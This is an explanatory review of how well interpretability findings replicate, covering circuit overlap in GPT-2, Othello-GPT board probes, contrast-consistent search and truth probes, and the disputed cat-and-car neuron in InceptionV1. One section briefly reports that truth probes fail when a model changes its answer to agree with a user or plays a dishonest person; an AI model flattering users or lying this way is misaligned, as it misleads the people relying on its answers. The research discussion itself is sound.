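For the model and task that Wang and colleagues studied, the overlap across bootstrap samples was 0.67. This is below the minimum of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest, though two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.67 still share about 80% of their edges. The overlap was higher when the team generated new datasets (0.88) or paraphrased the sentences (0.89), which they take as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual edges. Part of the difference may also come from the bootstrap itself, because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original examples, some of them several times.

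The choice of settings can reduce reproducibility more than the choice of sentences. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, the team produced 330 circuits by varying several settings together. The circuits all came from the same small part of the network, 464 of its 32,491 edges, but only seven edges appeared in more than 80% of them.

Méloux and colleagues say their results are consistent with both noisy scores and a lack of identifiability, and that more data could help only with the noise. They also point out that the Jaccard index treats every edge as equally important, so it could miss a stable core of edges when the edges around it vary.

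### Different circuits that do the same job

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for such a core. They used a simpler task than the Mary sentence, in which the model sees a string of unrelated words, then the start of the string again, and has to continue it. After "A B C D … A B C", the answer is D. They kept the task fixed and varied how common the words were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. With three fresh datasets for each condition and five Pythia models, they obtained 75 circuits. They found the circuits with ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and makes a removal permanent if the output barely changes.

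Circuits from the same frequency band differed in many of their edges but worked about equally well on each other's data. In the largest model, they had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, and only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches. A circuit tested on another dataset from the same band had 99.0% to 101.7% of its accuracy on its own dataset.

Transfer between bands was less even. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits found with common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the others, which probably explains the difference. To test whether the extra edges were specialised, the team added each band's own edges to the edges common to all bands. These additions helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as the band they came from.

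The size of the core depends on how many conditions an edge must appear in. Edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Adding the edges that appeared in three or four conditions, to form a majority core, closed at least 99% of the remaining gap to the full circuit in every model except the smallest, which was poor at the task. The strict core recovers too little because the network has several routes for the same information, and different searches keep different routes. In a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, the majority core again recovered nearly all of the accuracy.

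To check that the test doesn't find all circuits interchangeable, the team also built a case where they should differ. They trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This is good evidence that the method can detect separate mechanisms when they exist.

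The study also gives reason for caution about node-level scores. In the largest model, keeping every outgoing connection of the components in the strict core, instead of only the selected edges, raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. Miller and colleagues found the opposite for the Mary circuit, where edge ablation gave the higher score. The two results are compatible because they come from different circuits and different measures, and a circuit's logit difference can exceed the full model's, while accuracy near 100% has almost no room to rise. But together they rule out any simple correction between node-level and edge-level scores.

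### Certified circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the instability by repeating an ordinary circuit search 1,000 times, each time after deleting examples at random. The method keeps a component only if nearly all the runs include it, and when the runs disagree, it abstains and leaves the component out.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the team started with 100 sentences, deleted each with probability 0.95 in every run, and kept edges that won more than 90% of the runs' votes. If someone changes nine sentences, a run can differ only if at least one of the nine survives deletion, which has probability 1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.37. An edge with 90% of the votes therefore keeps at least 53%, a majority, whichever nine sentences change. The paper says that the circuit "provably remains unchanged", which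 is a little stronger than this argument supports, because an edge that fell to 53% would miss the 90% cut-off if someone ran the whole procedure again.

The certified circuit matched the perfect accuracy of the circuit found by ordinary search on this task, with 58% fewer edges. It still kept 12.9% of the model's edges, or roughly 4,200, which is far too many to describe one by one, as Wang and colleagues did with the attention heads in their circuit.

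The paper's most striking stability result comes from image models, where the team certified circuits for 100 image classes using 40 random seeds. Average overlap between seeds was 0.973, and it stayed above 0.95 even for the ten least stable classes. But every run started from the same images, and the seed changed only which ones each run deleted. This is a method-seed retest, and high overlap is expected from a procedure that pools 1,000 runs. It doesn't show that certified circuits would hold up in the bootstrap test, where the data change. A more relevant experiment repeated the search on unusual or distorted images of the same classes. Certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary ones there too, although overlap varied widely for both on one of the four image sets.

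### Edges and kinds of heads

Low edge overlap is strong evidence against treating any one edge list as *the* circuit, but much weaker evidence against the claim that GPT-2 small has name movers and S-inhibition heads. For example, there are 12 possible connections between the four S-inhibition heads and the three name movers. One search could keep six of these and another the other six, with all seven heads in both circuits. The Jaccard index would then be 0 for the edges and 1 for the heads.

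Something similar happened in the copying task. The edges varied, but the heads known to carry out copying were concentrated in the shared core. In the largest model, the core included all 25 heads with the expected attention pattern. Because the task and models were different, this supports the point about the Mary circuit only by analogy.

The classes of heads are also supported by a test that doesn't depend on an edge list. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should make errors more likely. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length didn't cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit,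 but the result matches what their account predicts.

Other findings challenge the original account more seriously. The circuit failed its hardest completeness test, and its faithfulness varies widely between sentences. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fall into families that depend on the sentence template. The same name-mover head could carry quite different internal signals in different templates while doing the same general job. If so, "name mover" is a sound description of what the head does, but the 2022 account of how it finds the name may fit some templates better than others.

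The classes of heads have held up fairly well, but the exact circuit and its 87% score have not. A more direct test of the classes would be to identify what each head does in each of the 100 bootstrap circuits and measure how much the roles overlap. Méloux and colleagues measured overlap only in edges, so that question remains open even for the most studied circuit.

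## Probes for board positions and for truth

Besides findings about circuits, researchers have retested two well-known probing results unusually thoroughly. One concerns a network trained on moves in a board game, and the other concerns a method for finding which statements a language model represents as true. Many of the original measurements held up, but their interpretation changed.

### Training and scoring a linear probe

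To build a probe for a yes-or-no property, a researcher runs the network on many labelled inputs and records an activation vector x for each. The probe then computes

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Here w · x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. Suppose x has two numbers, w = (2, −1) and b = 0. If x = (1.5, 1), the total is 3 − 1 = 2, so p ≈ 0.88 and the answer is yes. If x = (0.5, 3), the total is 1 − 3 = −2, so p ≈ 0.12 and the answer is no. Training adjusts w and b to bring the probabilities closer to the labels, while the network stays fixed. The researcher then scores the probe on inputs held back from training.

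When there are more than two possible answers, the probe has a set of weights for each and outputs the answer with the highest total. A nonlinear probe adds a small layer before this step, so it can combine activations in more complicated ways. It can detect information that a linear probe would miss, but it may also compute the answer itself from simpler information.

### One network, two sets of labels

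In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A new disc flips any line of opposing discs between it and another disc of its own colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games written as lists of squares. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, yet the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. When the team left out of training all games that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, the rate was 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

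The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of 47%. The lowest error rate for linear probes was 20.4%, not far from the 26.7% they reached on an untrained copy of the network, while nonlinear probes reached 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation did not have a simple linear form. This was a problem for interpretability because many of its methods assume that features are directions in activation space.

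Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, found a solution by looking at individual neurons. One of them responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. The network seemed to track whether a disc belonged to the player about to move. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" and trained linear probes again. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, repeated the comparison with new probes. The table gives the lowest error rates from the 2022 and 2023 papers, and the 2026 rates at the layer Garg selected.

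| Probe and labels | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 20.4% | 25.0% | 25.5% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 1.7% | 1.3% | 10.8% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | not tested | 0.4% | 1.4% |

All three studies used the same trained network, so the differences in their results come from the labels, the probes and the test games. Garg trained the probes on fewer positions, which may explain why the nonlinear probe was weaker.

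An example shows why the labels matter so much. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Suppose the network stores m = c × t, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours".

| Disc | Player to move | c | t | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Black | White | +1 | −1 | −1 |
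| White | White | −1 | −1 | +1 |

A black disc gives m = +1 on one turn and −1 on the next, so no single weight on m can pick out black discs. Adding t doesn't help a linear probe, because the disc is black only when m and t match, and no weighted sum of the two can separate matches from mismatches. A nonlinear probe can make the comparison, and Nanda suspects that the 2022 probes did this. Supporting this, linear probes trained on only odd or only even moves were nearly perfect, and they worked reasonably well on the other moves once Nanda flipped their predictions.

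The 2022 error rates were correct, but they showed only that black and white were the wrong labels for a linear probe. Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions". The outcome wasn't obvious beforehand. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted a hidden linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both papers, had expected a truly nonlinear one.

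The linear black/white probe's accuracy of about 75% is also no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. Garg trained a classifier without using the network's activations. Its inputs were which player had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, and it did not work out any flips. It got 80% of squares right, more than the probe did. With the mine/yours labels, the same kind of classifier reached 81%, while the linear probe reached 98.6%.

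None of these scores shows that Othello-GPT uses the board to choose moves. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the activations until their nonlinear probe gave a different colour for one disc, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by just adding the "mine" or "yours" direction. Without any edit, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors when scored against the altered board. Li and colleagues' method reduced this to 0.12, and Nanda and colleagues' method reduced it to 0.10. This is strong evidence that the network uses the board. It may also choose moves another way, since in the second half of a game it often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board.

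The finding also seems to hold for other models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on Othello. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned similar board features.

### Contrast-consistent search

Labels for a probe of Othello board positions are beyond dispute because anyone can compute the board from the moves. Labels for truth come from people, and a probe trained on them may miss cases where the model has better information than the labelers. Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022).

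CCS starts with pairs of texts such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first group and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the probe can't simply read the last word. It then trains a linear probe to minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

L = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

Here p(yes) is the probability that the probe assigns to the text ending in "Yes", and p(no) is the same for "No". The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe that gives 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The loss doesn't determine whether a high probability means "true" or "false", so the paper reports whichever reading gives the higher accuracy.

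Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one option, averaged 67.2%, and probes trained with labels averaged 83.7%. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues argued that CCS works because few features other than truth are likely to be consistent in this way.

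Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this argument fails. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not. A probe with p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h has a loss of

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0,

which is the best possible. This is a failure of identifiability, because the loss doesn't favour truth over letter-counting. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could express every such property, or that training would find it.

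Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, then trained 50 probes with different random seeds on activations from Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model. The probes' accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance, and many of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more natural version, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers note that these probes may only have detected whether the word Alice used matched the answer at the end of the prompt.

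Ordinary changes to a prompt also affected CCS. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, an instruction to interpret each question literally improved CCS accuracy in Chinchilla, though the effect was less systematic in other models. Probes trained with labels worked well throughout the experiments, so the right answers could be read from the activations. But CCS, which uses no labels, often found a more prominent feature instead.

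Later reruns had mixed results. Schouten and Bloem (2025) ran CCS on Llama 2 in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, using nine datasets and 30 method seeds. It scored 99% or 100% on statements about cities, translations and number comparisons, with almost no variation between seeds. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% across seeds on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and averaged 54% on a similar dataset.

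Schouten and Bloem attribute CCS's unreliability to pairs of texts that differ in several ways at once. In a dataset about causes and effects, the most consistent direction separated pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones. The next most consistent direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time. They also replaced the random search with an exact calculation, which gives the same probe every time, but on the unreliable datasets its accuracy generally fell between that of the worst and best CCS seeds.

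*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports CCS accuracies of 67%, 63% and 53% on three other benchmarks, even with the best layer chosen for each. CCS can find truth when the paired texts differ in little else, but a low loss doesn't guarantee that it has.

### When the text gives the answer away

Researchers can avoid the identifiability problem by training truth probes with labels, but then the wording of the examples may leak the answer. Garg checked for this in several published results by training classifiers on short sequences of letters and words, without any activations. The classifiers' score is a baseline that the probe has to beat.

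One of these results is a 2023 claim by Marks and Tegmark that a linear direction separates true statements from false ones. On two of their datasets, which compare the sizes of numbers, a classifier using only the wording predicted the truth with 97% to 99% accuracy, so high probe accuracy on those datasets means very little. But when Garg trained the wording classifier on them and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it scored 49%. The published probes had scored 97% on the same transfer, which leakage from the wording can't explain.

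Chen and colleagues (2024) reported probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model with 94% to 98% accuracy. Text classifiers reached 92% to 98% because the role-played conversations were written to reveal these attributes, so cues in the text may explain the probes' accuracy. As Garg says, the probe scores neither show nor rule out that the model represents these attributes.

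In a study of geography, the advantage of probes over spelling depended heavily on the dataset. For places around the world, spelling explained 61% of the variation in location, while probes on two Llama 2 models explained 88% and 91%. For places within New York City, spelling explained 33% and the probes 22% and 36%. The probes did much better than spelling on the world dataset, but the New York results give no clear evidence that the models contain a map of the city. The spelling scores are minimum estimates, since a better text classifier might score higher.

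### Truth probes in 2026

A truth probe is most useful if it works on statements unlike its training data. Recent studies usually measure this with AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a score near 0 means the probe separates the statements but has the labels backwards.

Probes do sometimes score backwards, ranking false statements above true ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements without the word "not". From layer 4 they were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated versions was close to 0. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both. One possible explanation comes from Schouten and Bloem, who found separate directions for whether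 a statement is true and whether it would be true without the "not". The early probes may have been detecting the second property. As in Othello, the two labels agree on part of the data, here the statements without "not", and differ on the rest.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four. But the probes did little better than chance, at about 0.55, when the model changed its original answer to agree with a user. They also failed when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person and true statements were therefore labelled as lies. This second failure is less damaging, because a probe for factual truth should not follow the reversed labels.

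A single probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each, which shows that a shared direction exists. This doesn't show that the probe would catch a new kind of lie, because its training data now included examples of agreeing with the user. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found a similar pattern. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. Training on more than one dataset raised the scores of three instruction-tuned models by 23 to 42 percentage points on two of those datasets, but hardly helped the older GPT-2 models. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (November 2026) still described transfer between datasets as challenging.

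The shared direction was also not useful for controlling the model, even though it was easy to read. When Ying and colleagues pushed activations along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers, but pushing them along the shared direction made its performance slightly worse.

### Readable information and its use

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) examined what failed and successful probes can show, using mostly preregistered experiments. Merin made ten versions of each maths question that differed only in the last digit of one number, so any difference between their later activations must come from that digit. An ordinary probe applied at the end of the prompt identified the digit only 12% to 27% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

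Merin then subtracted the average activation of the ten versions, which removes what they have in common. Probes on what remained averaged between 79% and 88% accuracy in three models, and scored at least 92% in a fourth. The digit was present in the original activations, but its effect was small compared with the differences between questions. Training the ordinary probe on about 45,000 questions raised its accuracy to at most 52%. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is absent. But the subtraction can't replace an ordinary probe, because it requires all ten versions of a question.

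A probe's success is also ambiguous, because a probe that seems to find the result of a calculation may only be detecting the numbers that went into it. Every word or digit that Merin varied left a trace in the model's activations at the end of the prompt, even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence.

A network may not use a value at the place where a probe finds it, even if the network has computed that value. Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, for the capital of the country containing a given city, without naming the country. At one token, swapping in the directions for another country usually changed the answer to that country's capital. At a later token, a probe could identify the country with 92% to 100% accuracy, but replacing the entire activation there did not change the answer.

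Attention heads can pass several tests of this kind and still not do what a researcher thinks they do. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, searched three language models for heads that carry an instruction such as "add" or "subtract". In Qwen, ablating five heads badly damaged arithmetic with clock times. Probes could read task information from the selected heads, and restoring the leading head's activation on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it. Many studies would accept this as enough evidence to call it an addition head or something similar.

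Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.21. In a control where both prompts required the same operation, the source prompt's answer gained even more, 1.34. The head was carrying general information about the prompt, so the evidence doesn't support calling it a switch for addition.

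None of the heads Quirke tested transferred an operation cleanly. The full test covered only about eight of the fifteen combinations of model and task, and many older results lack confidence intervals. The method did move known task instructions into prompts that left the task open, but that is easier than overriding an instruction already in the prompt. In a control with small arithmetic transformers, the method found a state that could override the instruction in only one of three model seeds. A movable "add" signal could still exist in other components, or in a form this test can't detect.

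## Mixed-purpose neurons in an image model

Quirke's attention heads seemed to have one specific job but turned out to carry something more general. A longer-running dispute concerns a neuron in InceptionV1 that seemed to have two unrelated jobs. Google researchers introduced InceptionV1, an image classifier, in 2014, and early circuit research used it as its main test case. It sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, many of them dog breeds. A *neuron* is one unit in a layer that multiplies each of the previous layer's activations by a weight, adds the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Neuron 55 in layer 4e responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

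Many researchers took this as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In October 2026, one of the people who first made that argument withdrew it.

### Superposition

Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to seemingly unrelated inputs. In their 2020 essay *Zoom In*, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues made well known a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Anthropic (2023) used this neuron as its first example when arguing that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular explainer, quotes a fuller description of the neuron that also includes cat legs.

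The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three concepts only if some of them share a neuron.

| Photograph shows | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Violin | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 |

If n₁ and n₂ are the two activations, the next layer can recover all three concepts:

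cat = max(0, n₁ − n₂)
violin = max(0, n₂ − n₁)
car = max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 1)

A car correctly gives 0 for cat, 0 for violin and 1 for car. But a cat next to a violin also produces activations of 1 and 1, so the network wrongly detects a car. If such photographs are rare, the benefit of representing a third concept outweighs the occasional error. Larger layers can represent extra concepts with less interference, because a space with many dimensions can hold a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles.

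Neuron 1 responds to both cats and cars here, but nothing they have in common explains this. The scheme would work equally well if "car" and "violin" were swapped. If real networks do this, researchers learn almost nothing from knowing which concepts share a neuron. That is why many turned to sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts first.

A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition, however. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways polysemanticity can arise. In one, the network has enough neurons for its concepts, but the concepts don't line up with individual neurons. For example, in a network with two neurons and two concepts, a cat might raise the activation of both neurons, while a car raises the first and lowers the second. The first neuron then responds to both cats and cars.

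*Zoom In* therefore needed evidence of the mechanism, and it presented one circuit. A car feature in one layer appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, as the formula for "car" above does using both neurons.

### What Cammarata changed his mind about

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long, informal essay that he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata now rejects both examples. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Leiphone's *推翻一切！* ("Overturning Everything!", 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the new experiments in some detail.

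The original researchers had relied partly on *feature visualisation*, in which an algorithm adjusts an image's pixels to make a neuron respond as strongly as possible. Because the training photographs contain so many cats and dogs, whiskers and fur tend to appear in the synthetic image whether or not the neuron detects them. According to Leiphone, Cammarata's team made the algorithm follow the way real images activate the neuron, and also looked at what lowers the neuron's total.

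On this evidence the neuron detects V shapes. Foxes' pointed faces and the V-shaped jets from fireboats activate it, while balls, wheels and other round objects suppress it. The original observation was correct, since the neuron does respond to cat faces and car fronts, but the description missed a simpler pattern, as the black and white labels did in Othello. The response to fireboats is good evidence for the new description because nobody would have predicted it from "cats and cars". A complete account would also have to explain why the neuron responds to cat legs.

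The second retraction matters more, because the car-to-dog circuit was supposed to demonstrate superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses the combination that was supposed to encode the car. Leiphone reports that the team traced and ablated the circuit's connections and concluded that the "dog" neurons detect a symmetrical object facing the camera. A car seen from the front would activate them because it fits that description. Cammarata also says that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit with the required structure. If so, the case for this mechanism in InceptionV1 rested on a single example for six years.

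### Recursive generalization

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by what he calls *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect something related as well, and then something related to that. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then also detected "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last steps would call the neuron polysemantic.

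On this account, unlike in superposition, the features that share a neuron are related, and the relation can be seen in the order in which the neuron learned them. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture, followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret, and reports that they began responding to features related to the ones they already detected.

A determined observer can find a connection between almost any two things. Leiphone's example is a neuron that starts by responding to rapeseed flowers and ends up responding to broccoli, by way of dogs in flower fields. A useful control would be to show people invented histories, with steps drawn at random from different neurons, and check whether they find these equally convincing. Retraining the model with new seeds would also help. If the V shape explains why cats and cars share a neuron, they should share one in other training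 runs more often than an arbitrary pair does.

### Better architectures and fewer neurons

Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. After he made ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, he found 99–100% of the layer easily interpretable. If superposition comes from a shortage of neurons, the improved network should have been just as hard to interpret. He blames the original architecture, which made the later layers "overflow", and weak tools, which made those layers look even harder to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them generally interpretable at every size. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger version had a separate neuron for each.

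Leiphone describes a harsher test, in which the team cut layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no bypass, so later layers receive only what passes through those ten neurons. All ten were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten earlier neurons that had each detected curves at a particular angle.

This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't automatically produce arbitrary mixtures, but weaker evidence against superposition of rare concepts. The two-neuron scheme works only if cats and violins seldom appear together, whereas curves appear in nearly every photograph. Superposition would therefore do little to help a network that is short of neurons at this early layer, and its absence there isn't very surprising.

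The 99–100% figure is for the improved network, not the original InceptionV1, whose architecture Cammarata says still produces messy deep layers. The two networks have different architectures and trained weights, and they were studied with different tools, so the rise from "almost none" can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

### Who decides that a neuron is interpretable

The essay doesn't say who rated the neurons, what scoring rule they used or how many neurons the 99–100% figure covers. The last layer of the original InceptionV1 has 1,024 neurons, so the figure could be based on about a thousand judgements or on a much smaller sample. Cammarata describes the improved version as the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands, which suggests that his own judgement played a large part. He has put the network online, so other people can look at its neurons and judge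 them for themselves.

The figures for language models come with more explanation. Cammarata did preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model whose neurons can have positive or negative activations. He counts each direction as a "pole" and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations a rater includes and on what counts as one thing. He included a number partly because early readers felt lost without one.

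In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The difference between this result and the 90% figure doesn't show how much networks have changed, because the two projects studied different models with different tools and standards, and automatic labels vary.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from November, has a clearer scoring method. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would activate on a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That's a fairly easy comparison, since a vague description such as "American geography" could separate a passage about Colorado from most random text. Passages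 that nearly match the description would be a harder test. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Cammarata is a co-author, so the paper isn't an independent check, and it doesn't test the image models.

### Objections, and where superposition might survive

Several researchers thought the post claimed too much, according to *MIT Technology Review* reporting summarised in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and thought the post would give the public an unrealistic impression. Cammarata accepted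 that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Combinations matter because a network can have readable neurons and still be very hard to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their prediction error from rising more than 2.9% above normal, the limit Tigges and colleagues had used. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron had a one-line description, nobody could read 286,000 descriptions to explain one token. inneratom-ai also plans a labelling study of the 90% claim, which would test Cammarata's central judgement more directly.

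Another objection concerns the examples researchers use to interpret a neuron. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replied to Goodfire on 14 November by asking which prompts and documents had produced its results. Safety researchers want explanations that predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so a neuron that makes sense on ordinary text may not be much help. testingthewaters suggests testing on gibberish, attempts to get round a model's safety training, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. The reply concerns language models, but the same problem applies to the V detector. A description that fits photographs from one collection may fail on medical scans or line drawings, and resampling from the original collection wouldn't reveal this.

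Other work supports part of Cammarata's argument. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons contribute to a language model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model activated for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel. The answers were "John the Ripper" and "John", and in both cases the neuron was adding "John" to the output.

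Superposition could still be common outside neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, where there is more need for compression, but thinks that having it everywhere would cause too much interference. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, while many newer image models do, including ConvNeXt, which Leiphone names in connection with the 99% figure. The newer networks might have clean neurons partly because superposition occurs in their residual streams instead. Counting interpretable neurons wouldn't test this explanation.

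### Curve detectors

The same early research also described neurons that respond to curved edges, each at its own preferred angle. *Zoom In* reported them in the image models AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. It presented the broader idea, that different networks learn the same features, as speculation.

*Curve Detectors*, a follow-up study of InceptionV1, made two stronger claims about the model's curve-detecting neurons. The first was that they have no meaningful secondary function. The researchers sorted images by how strongly they activated each neuron, including the weakly activating images that a list of top images leaves out, and concluded that any second function would have to be rare. The second claim was that the neurons together detect curves at every angle.

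The claim about coverage needed correcting. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same early layers and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps between the known ones. It also split some polysemantic neurons into more specific features. This is consistent with Cammarata's account, because a broad neuron can be split into narrower parts that are still related.

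The finding that image models contain curve detectors has held up much better than the superposition explanation of the cat-and-car neuron. Researchers found curve detectors in several architectures from the start, and checked their description against weak activations as well as strong ones. The number of detectors is less fundamental, since the network with only ten neurons in layer 3b had one general neuron for curves and rings instead of separate detectors. The claim that a network detects curves is therefore safer to generalize to other networks than any list of the neurons that do it.

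## Networks trained on group arithmetic

Checking whether a finding holds in other networks usually means retraining, which takes a lot of compute. Small networks that learn arithmetic need so little that researchers can train a hundred of them with different model seeds. Researchers can also try every possible input and inspect every weight. If several teams can't agree on how these networks work, they are unlikely to agree on how a language model works.

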